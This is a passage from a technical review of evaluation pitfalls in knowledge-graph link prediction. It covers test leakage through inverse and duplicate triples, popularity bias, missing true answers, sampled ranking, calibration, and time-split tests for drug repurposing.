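WN18RR omits the inverse pairs but keeps three symmetric relations. For about a third of its test triples, the training set contains the reverse, such as (inquire, derivationally_related_form, question) for (question, derivationally_related_form, inquire). A simple rule gets a Hits@1 of 97.85% on these three relations, and the inverse model's remaining score of 0.35 comes from them. The rule learner AMIE seems to have done little more than apply such a rule on WN18RR. Its Hits@10 was about 93% on the many-to-many relations, which are mostly symmetric, and about 1% on the one-to-many and many-to-one relations.

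FB15k-237 still contains all-pairs relations, such as the city–month relation, on which TransE has an MRR of 0.98. Akrami and colleagues also think the dataset's creators went too far in removing test triples whose entities were already linked in training by another relation. Many people die in the town where they were born, but birthplace and place of death are different facts, and it is reasonable to predict one from the other.

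### Is using an inverse cheating?

Akrami and colleagues regard the reversed triples as leakage because Freebase created each fact and its reverse together, so no user would ever find one present and the other missing. A model that does well by reversing triples has learned to solve a problem that exists only because of the random split.

Inferring a reverse link is still valid. If Ivo is Lena's parent, then Lena is Ivo's child, and the stated triple fully supports the inferred one. A graph assembled from several sources may state a fact in only one direction, so Akrami and colleagues accept that some reverse triples are worth predicting. RotatE can represent inversion, and its high score on WN18 is decent evidence that it learns the pattern. Inversion is not trivial for every kind of system, since language models trained on one direction often fail on the other.

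The disagreement is about which conclusion a score supports. FB15k can show that a model handles inverses, but not which model would best fill the gaps in Freebase, and researchers mostly used it for that. If a graph really lacks the reversed triples, a person can declare the two relations inverse and let a reasoner add them with certainty, so an embedding model offers little even there. A fair test could keep the inverse relations and report their scores separately, as Akrami and colleagues recommend for all-pairs relations.

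### Redundancy in drug and disease graphs

Biomedical graphs are especially prone to duplicates because their builders merge many databases. The Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph, built to search for COVID-19 treatments, combines six databases and recent papers into 5.9 million triples. Madeddu, Testa and colleagues (2026), in *VitaGraph*, cleaned it and found 842,262 duplicate triples. Some drugs had two identifiers, and some relations had several names. Duplicate entities also leak answers. If Zelorine appears under two identifiers, a triple for one may be in the test set while the same triple for the other is in the training set.

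Madeddu and colleagues checked random splits of the original graph and found that 65.5% of the test triples for protein interactions had a counterpart in the training set. For drug repurposing, which in their tests meant predicting links between drugs and genes, the share was 18.7%. They attribute most of the performance on the original graph to such leaks. But when they trained three graph neural networks on each task, AUROC (a measure of how well a model separates true links from false ones) fell after cleaning in four of the six cases and rose in two, before they added new features to the cleaned graph.

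Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect more carefully in *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage*. They trained ten models on ShepherdKG, a graph of over five million triples about rare diseases. Seven were plain embedding models, and three were graph neural networks that use RESCAL's scoring formula.

ShepherdKG has three undirected relations: similarity between drugs, similarity between diseases, and interaction between proteins. Most embedding models expect directed relations, so researchers commonly add a reversed copy of each triple under a new name, such as drug_drug_rev. Brière and colleagues did this in both versions of their experiment. In one, they then split the triples at random. In the other, they removed from the training set the reverse of every validation or test triple.

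| Model | MRR, random split | MRR, copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| ANALOGY | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| HolE | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| TransE | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Without the copies, ComplEx's score fell by 35% and it lost its lead, leaving RESCAL as the best of the plain embedding models. The worst case was similarity between diseases, where ComplEx and ANALOGY, another multiplying model, scored up to 0.6 with the copies and less than 0.1 without them. The overall scores of the graph neural networks changed by at most 0.006, and the best, GCNmax, scored 0.46 without the copies. Brière and colleagues found the same general pattern on two other graphs, BioKG and Hetionet.

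The leak in ShepherdKG therefore came from a routine data preparation step. The usual search for duplicate relations in the original graph had found none. *KGATE* (2026) describes training software that automatically adds the reversed copies and keeps them out of the training set.

### Popularity as a shortcut

Removing redundant triples does not stop a model from guessing popular entities. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a common test strongly rewards such guesses in networks whose links have no types. In this test, a model must tell hidden links from randomly chosen pairs of unlinked nodes.

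The two groups of pairs differ in a way that has nothing to do with what links them. A node with 50 links appears 50 times in the list of links, so a random draw from that list is 50 times as likely to pick it as a node with one link. A random draw from the list of nodes is equally likely to pick either. If p(k) is the share of nodes with degree k and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree, the nodes in the real pairs follow

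p_real(k) = k · p(k) / ⟨k⟩

while the nodes in the false pairs simply follow p(k).

Multiplying the degrees of the two nodes therefore gives a useful score, even though it ignores everything else about the network. Aiyappa and colleagues tested it on 90 networks with AUC-ROC, the probability that a real pair scores higher than a false one. The degree score averaged 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and ranked 13th of 26 methods, ahead of half of the more sophisticated ones.

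They also worked out why the degree score does best on networks with very uneven degrees. If the logarithm of the degree follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the degrees of linked nodes are otherwise unrelated, their formula for the score's AUC-ROC simplifies to Φ(σ), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than σ. This is 0.84 for σ = 1 and 0.98 for σ = 2, so the degree score is nearly perfect on some networks.

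Their correction changes how the false pairs come about:

1. List every node as many times as it has links.
2. Draw two entries at random from this list.
3. Keep the pair as a false example if the two nodes are different and not linked.

Popular nodes are now as common in the false pairs as in the real ones. The degree score fell from 0.83 to 0.54 and ranked last. Among the other methods, GCN, a standard graph neural network, rose from 14th to 2nd, and a path-counting method fell from 2nd to 10th. The new ranking also agreed better with how well the methods picked likely neighbours for each node from the whole network, which is closer to how people use them.

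Making the false pairs harder may not help unless they match the real pairs in degree. In *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026), the AUC-ROC of a degree score rose slightly, from 0.978 to 0.985 and 0.989, when the false pairs were close in the network or similar in content. It fell to 0.550 only when they matched the real pairs in degree.

Knowledge graph tests usually rank all entities instead of judging pairs, but popular entities weigh heavily there too. *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (2025) proposes giving each query the weight

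w = 1 / (ε + δ)^β

where δ is the number of training triples that contain the correct answer, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and β sets the strength of the correction. With β = 0 all queries count equally. With β = 1, an answer with 2 training triples counts about 500 times as much as one with 1,000. Moon and colleagues found that such weighting changes which models look best. In their examples, TuckER did much worse on rare answers than on popular ones, while ComplEx still ranked four rare answers 2nd, 2nd, 9th and 9th. The choice of β is a judgement about what the predictions are for, so two researchers can reach different rankings from the same results.

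### Shuffling the links but keeping the degrees

These results show that a model can score well on a test by favoring popular entities, but they do not show whether a given model does so. One way to find out is to shuffle the training links so that only popularity is preserved, then retrain the model. Earlier researchers had used such a test on programs meant to predict protein interactions from the proteins' sequences. The programs still worked after the shuffle had made the training interactions biologically meaningless, so they had been relying on features such as degree, the number of interactions each protein has.

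Brière and colleagues applied the idea to the links between drugs and the diseases they are indicated for. They shuffled the diseases among these triples, so that each drug kept its number of diseases and each disease its number of drugs. Padrexol might then be linked to an unrelated illness instead of Harsen disease. They shuffled before splitting the data, so the test triples were random pairs as well. A model that had used only degree should score about the same as before.

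On ShepherdKG, MRR for these links fell to 0.02 for RESCAL (from 0.27), ANALOGY (from 0.21) and ComplEx (from 0.20). Degree alone therefore gave these models almost no help in predicting the links.

The results for the other models and graphs were less clear. On ShepherdKG the graph neural networks scored below 0.07 with or without shuffling, so shuffling could not lower their scores much. The plain embedding models did equally poorly on BioKG. But the score of GCNmax, the best model on BioKG by a wide margin, fell only from 0.54 to 0.50, and the graph attention network still reached 0.22 after shuffling. Random pairs contain no medical knowledge, so almost all of GCNmax's original score must have come from something the shuffle preserved. Brière and colleagues found that the vectors of these networks encode degree, but they note that other features of the graph's shape may also survive a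 shuffle.

Degree is nearly enough in Aiyappa and colleagues' test and nearly useless to RESCAL, mostly because the two tests measure different things. Degree can separate real links from random pairs and still be very poor at picking out one disease. An AUC-ROC of 0.83 means that the real pair beats a random false one 83% of the time. If the same score ranks 10,000 candidates for a single drug and the right disease beats 83% of them, that disease ranks about 1,700th and adds only 0.0006 to the sum behind MRR.

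Aiyappa and colleagues show how much a degree score can achieve on the standard test, while Brière and colleagues show that certain trained models do not depend on degree alone. A model may still use degree together with other evidence. In Brière and colleagues' results, every model did significantly better on test triples in which the drug or the disease had more than ten known indications than on those in which neither did. The models are not necessarily taking a shortcut, since they also have more to learn from when a drug has many known uses. But an average score mostly reflects performance on well-studied drugs and diseases.

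A shuffle can also miss shortcuts. Brière and colleagues mention a study of drug combinations in which rewiring the network revealed no shortcut, but shuffling the strengths of the links showed that the models had been using the total strength of each drug's links.

### A list of treatments for rare diseases

Brière and colleagues then tested the same models on links from outside the graphs. They started with 4,915 pairs from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, each consisting of a drug and a rare disease for which it is indicated. They kept the 829 pairs whose drug and disease both occur in ShepherdKG. The graph already contained 164 of these pairs, which they removed from it.

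RESCAL put the correct answer in its top ten for 46% of the queries on the random test set, but for only 3.1% on the Orphanet list, where its MRR was 0.016. It was still the best of the plain embedding models. On BioKG, GCNmax's MRR fell from 0.54 to 0.002, which fits the suspicion that its high score had little to do with medicine. Models' scores also fell sharply on Hetionet, but only 12 of the Orphanet pairs were usable there.

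One reason is that the entities on the list are less connected. The median drug on it has 529 training triples, against 1,196 for drugs in the random test set, and both the drugs and the diseases have fewer known indications. To see how much this matters, Brière and colleagues made two harder splits:

| Test for RESCAL on ShepherdKG | MRR |
|---|---|
| Random split | 0.27 |
| No test drug has an indication in training | 0.16 |
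| No test disease has a drug in training | 0.09 |
| Orphanet list, best result with any split | 0.016 |

In the second and third rows, the drugs and diseases still appear in training through their other relations, such as the proteins a drug acts on, and RESCAL could evidently use some of that information. But its score of 0.09 on diseases with no known drug is more than five times its score on Orphanet, so missing indications explain only part of the drop.

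The rest may come from how little the graph records about rare diseases. Some may also arise because a database of rare-disease treatments counts indications that the graph's own sources would not. The Orphanet test cannot show whether the model fails to infer treatments or the graph lacks the evidence to infer them. Either way, someone who chose GCNmax for its 0.54 and used it on rare diseases would get almost nothing useful.

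### Multi-step questions that need only one prediction

Random splits also make some tests of multi-step reasoning easier than they look. Researchers test whether models can answer two-hop questions, such as "In which town does Mara's child live?", when the graph is incomplete. If the graph states that Ivo is Mara's child and lacks only the town where he lives, the model has to predict one link and can look up the other. Gregucci and colleagues call this partial inference. In full inference, every link on the path to the answer is missing.

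A 2025 analysis found that most questions in the standard benchmarks require inferring only some of their links, and that the best models do far worse when they have to infer every link. Random splitting would explain why the benchmarks contain so few of these harder questions. If a split hides 10% of the triples at random, a chain of two links is missing exactly one with a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and both with a probability of 1%. So about 95% of the two-link questions that need any prediction need only one link predicted. A chain of three links is missing all of them with a probability of 0.1%.

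Gregucci and colleagues built new versions of the benchmarks with a better balance of questions. Brunink, Daza and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Still Counts*, used them to compare five trained models with a method that needs no training, called RELAX. It answers a question by ignoring parts of it. Asked where Aaron Judge's baseball team is located, it works as follows:

1. It replaces Judge with "anyone" and counts how many paths from any player through any team reach each place.
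2. It breaks ties by counting how many links of the last kind, located_in, lead to each place.
3. It breaks any remaining ties by the total number of links that lead to each place.

RELAX would give the same answer for any baseball player, so its score shows how well a method can do using only popularity and the form of the question. The table compares its MRR with that of QTO, one of the strongest trained models. The questions in ICEWS18+H are about events later than those in the training data.

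| Question | FB15k237+H: QTO | RELAX | NELL995+H: QTO | RELAX | ICEWS18+H: QTO | RELAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 0.467 | 0.315 | 0.603 | 0.351 | 0.166 | 0.061 |
| Chain of two | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.098 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Chain of three | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.052 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Two conditions on one answer | 0.087 | 0.052 | 0.146 | 0.124 | 0.157 | 0.016 |

Scores for chains are very low, and on two of the three datasets QTO is at best barely better than RELAX at chains of three. Brunink and colleagues conclude that no trained model consistently beats RELAX. This slightly understates QTO's performance, since it beats RELAX in 20 of the 21 combinations of dataset and question type that they report, often by a wide margin when a question sets several conditions. The other trained models lose to RELAX more often, and one of them, ConE, does no better than RELAX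 on most ICEWS18+H questions.

The top answers of QTO and its rivals overlap little with those of RELAX, and combining the two lists improves the results, so these models are not simply counting paths. But every model that Brunink and colleagues tested is weak at chaining several uncertain links, an ability the original benchmarks seemed to demonstrate.

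## Deciding which predictions count as wrong

A knowledge graph lists true triples but no false ones, so every test of link prediction needs another source of wrong answers. Researchers count all absent triples as wrong, count a random sample of them as wrong, or check them by hand. This choice affects which model looks best and how far anyone can trust its predictions.

### True answers that count as mistakes

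Filtering cannot remove true answers that the graph lacks, so the standard ranking test counts them as wrong. In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) asked a model trained on FB15k-237 which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics. The test set held two answers, swimming and sailing. Both ranked fifth, so the MRR was 0.20. The four sports ranked above them, water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, were also part of those Games. Counting the missing sports as answers raised the MRR to 0.82.

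Moon and colleagues found a similar case with ComplEx on YAGO3-10. The model had to name places in Quebec. The hidden answer, Rosemère, ranked 9th after filtering. Seven of the eight entities above it were also in Quebec, but the graph did not contain those facts.

Such gaps in the test set can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose four people whose homes are not in the training set live in Torvel, and the test set gives the home of only one of them, Nils. Model A ranks Nils 1st and the other three 20th, 30th and 40th. Model B ranks the other three 1st to 3rd and Nils 4th.

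| | Rank of Nils | Reported MRR | MRR with all four in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Model B | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Model B ranks all four residents ahead of everybody else, which is a perfect result, yet its reported score is a quarter of model A's. Model A scored higher partly because the test set happened to contain Nils. If the test set contained one of the four residents chosen at random, model A would average 0.28 and model B 0.52. Model B would then score higher, but its score would still be about half of what a perfect ranking should get.

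Yang and colleagues worked out the general case. Let N be the number of correct answers to a query outside the training set, β the share of them that the graph lacks, and ℓ the probability that the model recognises a correct answer. If N is large, the expected score is roughly

MRR ≈ (ln(ℓ · β · (N + 2)) + 0.577) / (β · (N + 1))

If a query has 43 correct answers and the graph lacks 35% of them, a perfect model scores about 0.22, and a model that recognises only half of the answers still scores 0.17. Because the scores are so close, chance can put two models in the wrong order. Keeping that risk below 5% in this example takes at least 1,140 test queries when comparing models with ℓ = 0.70 and ℓ = 0.75, and 28,500 when comparing 0.70 and 0.71. FB15k-237 has 40,932 test queries, so chance matters mainly for smaller test sets and very close scores. The problem does not arise for queries with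 a single answer, such as a person's birthplace.

More queries don't help if the missing facts are of a particular kind. For example, if curators have already used one type of model to fill a graph's gaps, the facts still missing are those that this type cannot find. A different type of model that finds them gets worse ranks because the test counts them as wrong, so the test favours the type the curators used.

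To test the theory, Yang and colleagues needed a graph with no gaps, so they generated an artificial family tree with 192,532 facts. They trained 18 models and scored each on the complete test set and on copies with facts missing. With a quarter of the facts missing, some versions of one model scored lower than a version of another model that they had outscored on the complete set. The rankings from the complete and incomplete sets disagreed more when the researchers used a ComplEx model's predictions to choose which facts to remove.

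### Measures that depend less on the top of the list

Missing answers distort MRR because it depends so heavily on the top of the list. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend also using a measure that falls more slowly as rank increases, such as log-MRR, which replaces 1/rank with 1/log₂(rank + 1). If both measures score the same model higher, the result is more credible.

Moon and colleagues repeated the family-tree test with ten versions of RotatE and ComplEx. Hits@k and p-MRR, another of the slower measures, still put the models in a different order when a quarter of the facts were missing. Their own measure, PROBE, mostly kept the order. It scores a rank as 1/rank^α, rescaled so that last place gets 0. As α approaches 0, with 10,000 candidates, rank 1 scores 1, rank 10 scores 0.75 and rank 100 scores 0.5. The test used one artificial graph with facts missing at random, so it does not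 cover the harder case of systematic gaps.

A measure that reduces credit more slowly as rank worsens also rewards answers that many users would never see. On WN18RR, the model HousE came last of six at the PROBE setting closest to MRR, and first at the setting that depends least on the top ranks. That first place is not a good reason to choose HousE for someone who reads only the first ten suggestions.

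### Ranking against a sample

On a large graph, ranking every entity for every query is slow, so some tests rank the hidden answer against a few hundred random candidates instead. This can change which model wins. Imagine 100,000 wrong candidates, from which the test draws 500, and two queries:

| | Ranks in the full list | MRR, full list | Expected MRR, sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 and 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
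| Model B | 100 and 100 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

Model B always ranks the correct answer 100th in the full list. Each of the 99 candidates ahead of it has only a 0.5% chance of being in the sample, so about 61% of the time the sample contains none of them and the correct answer ranks first.

Yang and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Krichene and Rendle, which showed that when very few wrong candidates are sampled, all ranking measures become equivalent to AUC-ROC, the probability that a true answer scores higher than a random false one. With a single wrong candidate, the rank is 1 or 2, so MRR equals (1 + AUC-ROC)/2. MRR is meant to show whether the right answer is at the very top, and sampling so few candidates discards that information.

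### Tied scores

Ties similarly inflate scores in a full ranking unless the evaluation program gives the right answer the average rank of its tied group. With averaging, if Torvel shares the top score with 999 other towns, it ranks 500.5th and adds only 0.002 to the sum used to calculate MRR, instead of the 1 it would add if ranked first. A program can also accidentally put the right answer first because of the order in which it lists tied entities.

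Ties between candidate answers inflated the published results of SimplE and NCRL. Moon and colleagues trace the rule of giving tied candidates their average rank to a 2020 re-evaluation. Earlier results are especially suspect if the model can give many candidates the same score.

### False triples that people have checked

Triple classification instead tests whether a model can tell if a given triple is true or false. It suits language models because they can answer in words. For instance, *Ontology-Enhanced Knowledge Graph Completion using Large Language Models* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a model to reply "True" or "False". The test needs false triples, but randomly corrupted ones are too easy, because a model can often reject them without knowing anything about the entity in question.

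Safavi and Koutra (2020), in *CoDEx*, built harder ones for a set of benchmarks drawn from Wikidata:

1. They trained five embedding models and had them predict tails.
2. They kept a prediction if it was in a model's top ten, had the same type as the true answer and was absent from the graph.
3. They labelled every remaining triple as true or false by hand, using Wikipedia, Wikidata and web searches.
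4. They drew the false test triples at random from those labelled false.

One result is (Vatican City, member_of, UNESCO), which is false even though the Vatican is a UNESCO World Heritage Site. The next table shows accuracy on CoDEx-M, the medium-sized benchmark, where half of the test triples are true, so guessing would score 50%. The middle column uses replacement tails drawn according to how often they occur as tails in the graph.

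| Model | Random tails | Common tails | Checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 97.7% | 92.1% | 81.8% |
| TransE | 98.6% | 93.2% | 79.7% |
| ComplEx | 98.4% | 93.0% | 82.4% |
| ConvE | 97.9% | 93.4% | 82.6% |
| TuckER | 97.7% | 92.0% | 82.3% |

All five models scored 15 to 19 points lower in the last column than in the first. TransE was the best on random tails and the worst on checked ones, so using the easy test to choose a model would have led to the wrong one. The checked triples are mistakes that these five models tended to make, so they may be harder for these models than for others.

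The labels involve judgement. Two other people checked 100 of the triples and agreed with Safavi and Koutra 89.5% of the time on average. Annotators were to label a triple "false" if they found no reliable support for it, and to reject "guitarist" as the occupation of someone known mainly for singing, even if that person plays the guitar. Some of the "false" triples may therefore be true.

A third label, "unknown", would avoid this. Yang and colleagues mention test sets from 2021 that label triples as true, false or unknown, and they note that models struggled to separate false triples from unknown ones. According to *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026), a model that confuses the two cannot distinguish a logical impossibility from a plausible new link. Zelorine's effect on Harsen disease would have to be labelled unknown.

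### When true links are rare

Most of the pairs that a reliable classifier labels true can be false. Suppose that 1,000 of one million drug–disease pairs are real treatments, and that a classifier recognises 90% of these (its sensitivity) and rejects 99% of the others (its specificity). It labels 900 real treatments and 9,990 other pairs as true, so about 92% of its positive predictions are wrong.

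| | Classifier says true | Classifier says false |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real treatments | 900 | 100 |
| 999,000 other pairs | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The classifier makes 10,890 positive predictions, of which 900 are right, so its precision is 8.3%. On a balanced test with 1,000 true and 1,000 false pairs, its precision would be 98.9%. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of candidates that are true, which is 0.1% in the first case and 50% in the second. For half of its positive predictions among the million pairs to be right, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.91%.

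The researcher can also narrow the candidates first. Suppose that 20,000 of the pairs link a drug to a disease through a shared protein, and that these include 500 of the real treatments. With the same error rates, the classifier would find 450 of them and make 195 false alarms, a precision of 70%. It would miss the other 500 real treatments, which are not among the candidates. The 70% is optimistic, because the remaining false pairs are more plausible, and the CoDEx results show how much harder plausible false triples are to reject.

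### Turning scores into probabilities

A user who knows how likely each prediction is to be true can decide which ones to accept, check or ignore. The raw scores of embedding models don't provide these probabilities. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (Safavi, Koutra and Meij, 2020) gives the example of a model that scores Indian citizenship for Beyoncé at 0.91, US citizenship at 0.04 and citizenship of "jazz music" at 0.02. The model ranks the right answer second, which is a good ranking, but its scores are useless as probabilities.

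A model is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are true, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, Safavi and colleagues sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that was correct. The average difference, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Platt scaling, a common way to improve calibration, replaces a score s with 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)) and fits a and b to triples held back from training.

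In a test where the models had to name the relation between two entities, such methods reduced TransE's error on a sample of Freebase from 0.795 to as little as 0.016. But the test counted every triple absent from the graph as false. When Safavi and colleagues obtained labels for predicted triples that the graph lacked, the methods worked much less well, as one would expect, since they had learned from data that treated absent triples as false.

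Calibration also needs a base rate. *Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (Tabacof and Costabello, 2019) shows how to supply one when the only false triples are random corruptions. If there are η corruptions for each true triple and the base rate is α, every true triple gets a weight of η and every corruption a weight of 1/α − 1. With 20 corruptions and a base rate of 0.1%, the weights are 20 and 999, so true triples make up 20/(20 + 20 × 999) = 0.1% of the total weight. The user has to know or guess α, and a wrong guess makes the probabilities wrong.

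The method worked almost as well as calibrating with the datasets' own false triples. On WN11, a sample of WordNet, it reduced TransE's Brier score (the average squared gap between the probability and the truth, coded as 1 or 0) from 0.443 to 0.088. Calibrating with the supplied false triples gave 0.087, and always answering 50% would give 0.25. But Safavi and Koutra note that early classification tests used sampled false triples, so this result may show little about plausible false triples.

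Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues (2026), in *BLADE*, tested that directly. Their model's calibration error on FB15k-237 was 0.018 with five ordinary corruptions for each true triple, and 0.036 when the false triples were near misses that another model had ranked highly. They also report a rise from 0.021 to 0.032 on CoDEx's checked triples, but at one point they call the result "expected", so it is less certain that they measured it. They claim calibration only for the kinds of candidates they tested.

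BLADE also estimates separately whether a triple is true and whether the graph would have recorded it. If p is the probability that the triple is true and ρ the probability that the graph records a true triple of this kind, then a triple the graph lacks is true with probability

p(1 − ρ) / (1 − pρ)

If p = 0.5 and the graph records 80% of true facts, a fact's absence from the graph lowers its probability to 0.17. If the graph records only 10%, the probability barely changes, at 0.47. The closed-world and open-world readings are the two extremes, with ρ = 1 and ρ close to 0. Only the product pρ can be estimated from the graph alone, so a relation that is rarely true looks the same as one that is rarely recorded. Estimating ρ therefore needs outside evidence, such as a sample that people have checked.

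### Checking predictions by hand

The most direct way to find out how many new predictions are true is to look them up. Only 30 to 40% of the predictions from AMIE's rules on YAGO2 were correct. All four higher-ranked answers in the Olympics check were true, as were seven of the eight in the Quebec check, but each check covered a single query that illustrates a problem.

One useful check is to judge a random sample of the predictions that somebody would use, such as each query's top answer after known facts are removed. If 30 out of 100 are true, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of true predictions in the whole set is 22% to 40%. The judges should not see which model made a prediction, and they need a way to mark it as undecidable.

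In a study by Safavi and colleagues, annotators who completed triples with the help of a model's predictions were faster and more accurate when they also saw calibrated confidence scores. But people can only confirm what some source records, so human checking works for a sports team's home town but not for an untested drug.

### Which measure for which purpose

| Purpose | Measure | Wrong answers to use |
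|---|---|---|
| Compare models on one graph | Filtered MRR with average ranks for ties, plus log-MRR | All entities |
| Give a person a short list for each query | Hits@k, with k the length of the list | All entities |
| Judge whether a proposed triple is true | Accuracy, reported separately for true and false triples | Plausible triples that people have checked |
| Add links to a graph automatically | Precision at the expected base rate | Candidates from the same source as in real use |
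| Decide which predictions to check first | Calibration error | Candidates from the same source as in real use |
| Estimate how many new links are true | Share of a random sample that people confirm | Predictions that fail the check |

When predicted triples are added automatically, the acceptable precision depends on how much harm a mistake does. A film recommender can still be useful with many wrong links, but a reasoner that treats each added triple as true will infer further errors from the wrong ones. A laboratory that can test 50 compounds needs high precision in its first 50 predictions and can ignore the rest of the ranking.

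## Predicting links that nobody has yet established

Every hidden test triple is a fact that somebody already knew. It is harder to show that a system has found a true relationship that nobody knew, because only later research can confirm it. In the classic example, a person found such a relationship by comparing article titles.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes lose their blood supply for a while, usually in the cold. He inferred this from two sets of medical articles that had no articles in common, one about the syndrome and one about fish oil. *EpiphaNet*, which describes a later discovery tool, and *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* report the links between them:

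| Link | In Raynaud's patients | Effect of fish oil |
|---|---|---|
| Blood viscosity (thickness) | high | lowers it |
| Ability of red blood cells to change shape | low | raises it |
| Clumping of platelets | high | lowers it |

Swanson called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge", because both halves have been published but nobody has put them together. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists other pairs that he connected, including magnesium and migraine. His work started the field of literature-based discovery.

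In graph terms, the three rows are two-hop paths, and the rule that connects them is only sometimes true. Thick blood might result from the syndrome or occur alongside it without causing harm, and in either case thinning the blood would not help.

In a trial published in 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah gave 32 patients capsules of fish oil or olive oil for several weeks and then exposed them to cold. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, 5 of 11 on fish oil no longer had an attack, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. If fish oil had no effect, a difference at least this favourable to it would still occur about 12% of the time. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not improve. The trial gave some support to Swanson's idea for primary Raynaud's, but it was too small to settle the matter, and fewer attacks do not show that thinner blood was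 the reason.

Three levels of evidence are easy to confuse. In 1986 fish oil was a plausible candidate, meaning there were reasons to test it. A confirmed association needs an experiment or independent patient data showing the expected effect in at least one setting, and the 1989 trial came close to that. An established treatment needs large randomised trials showing that patients do better, and fish oil did not reach this level.

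Programs that rerun Swanson's search do not place fish oil near the top. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything that shares intermediate concepts with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th by the number of shared concepts and 1,512th by a measure of how strongly they were related. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986 and ranked fish oil between 141st and 45th, depending on how strictly it filtered the concepts. Even 45th may be optimistic, because someone who already knows the right answer can tell which filter works best.

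Swanson may not have started from Raynaud's syndrome alone. In open discovery, a researcher starts with one concept and looks for unknown partners, while in closed discovery the researcher already suspects a pair and looks for what connects it. *EpiphaNet* describes him as searching outwards from the syndrome, but *Extending the mutual information measure* states that he did not use the open method. If he did not, he already suspected fish oil and looked for the connection, which is much easier than picking fish oil out of more than a thousand candidates.

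### Freezing the graph at a date

The search of pre-1986 records is a simple time-split test. Applied to a knowledge graph, such a test has four steps:

1. Researchers take the graph as it stood on a past date and train a model on it.
2. They tune the model on links that curators added somewhat later.
3. The model scores pairs that the old graph does not link.
4. The researchers check which of those pairs a still later version of the graph links.

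If the 2021 version of the graph lacks (Zelorine, treats, Harsen disease) and the 2024 version has it, a model trained on the 2021 version scores better the higher it ranks Zelorine among candidate treatments for the disease.

Mayers, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Time-resolved evaluation of compound repositioning predictions on a text-mined knowledge network*, used a time-resolved evaluation because the results of ordinary tests looked too good. Their model had an AUROC of 0.95 on randomly hidden treatments, yet repositioning programs had found new uses for few drugs.

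In *KG-bench*, Wei, Sasi and colleagues (2026) built a time split from dated releases of Open Targets, a public database of drugs, diseases and the proteins that drugs act on. They trained on the June 2021 release, tuned on links that first appeared in the June 2023 release, and tested on the June 2024 release. They also merged variants of the same drug, such as sildenafil and sildenafil citrate, and dropped broad disease categories, so that an old link could not reappear under another name. This left 996 drug–disease links for training.

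The best of six graph neural networks had an AUROC of 0.91 when the test contained one random unlinked pair for each new link. With 100 unlinked pairs for each new link, the best F1 was 0.28. If precision and recall were equal, 28% of the predicted treatments would be real, and the model would miss 72% of the new treatments. In a real search, true links would probably be even rarer.

Wei and colleagues then shuffled the drug–disease links while keeping the number of links for each drug and each disease the same. All six networks fell to chance, so popularity alone cannot explain their performance. Popularity still had an influence, as scores tended to be higher for pairs that had more links in training (rank correlation 0.57), and one network recommended some drugs for more than 2,000 diseases. That network also relied most on broad categories, such as the type of drug and the area of medicine.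 Knowing that a drug is for cancer is enough to reject many random pairs, but it does not show which cancer the drug treats.

Even a careful time split has weaknesses, because a link enters a database later than somebody first thinks of it. A drug approved for a disease in 2024 was usually already in trials in 2021, and curators sometimes enter old facts late. A correct prediction may therefore only identify a link that people were already working on.

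Companies and universities also tend to test well-known drugs on well-funded diseases, so a model that favours those drugs gets more of its predictions confirmed. A correct prediction about a neglected disease may count as wrong for decades because nobody has tested it.

Predictions can also influence the record that researchers later use to judge them. If doctors read that a model recommends Zelorine for Harsen disease and start prescribing it, patient records will link the two whether or not the drug works.

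Language models add a further problem because their training text may contain information from after the date at which the graph was frozen. For example, training text that runs to 2025 may include news of a treatment approved in 2024. Testing only links established after the model's training cut-off would avoid this, but it leaves few treatment links to test because new treatments take years to reach approval.

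### Hetionet and TxGNN

Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing*, looked for new uses of existing drugs. They combined 29 public databases into the graph Hetionet, which has 47,031 entities and about 2.25 million links. They then used it in four steps:

1. They listed all 1,206 types of path with two to four links that can join a drug to a disease. One type runs from a drug to a gene whose protein it binds, and on to a disease associated with that gene.
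2. For each drug–disease pair they counted the paths of each type, giving less weight to paths through highly connected entities.
3. They compared the counts with those in shuffled graphs that kept every entity's degree. For 709 path types, the real links helped to distinguish treatments from other pairs more than the shuffled ones did.
4. They trained a simple statistical model on 755 known treatments and scored 209,168 pairs.

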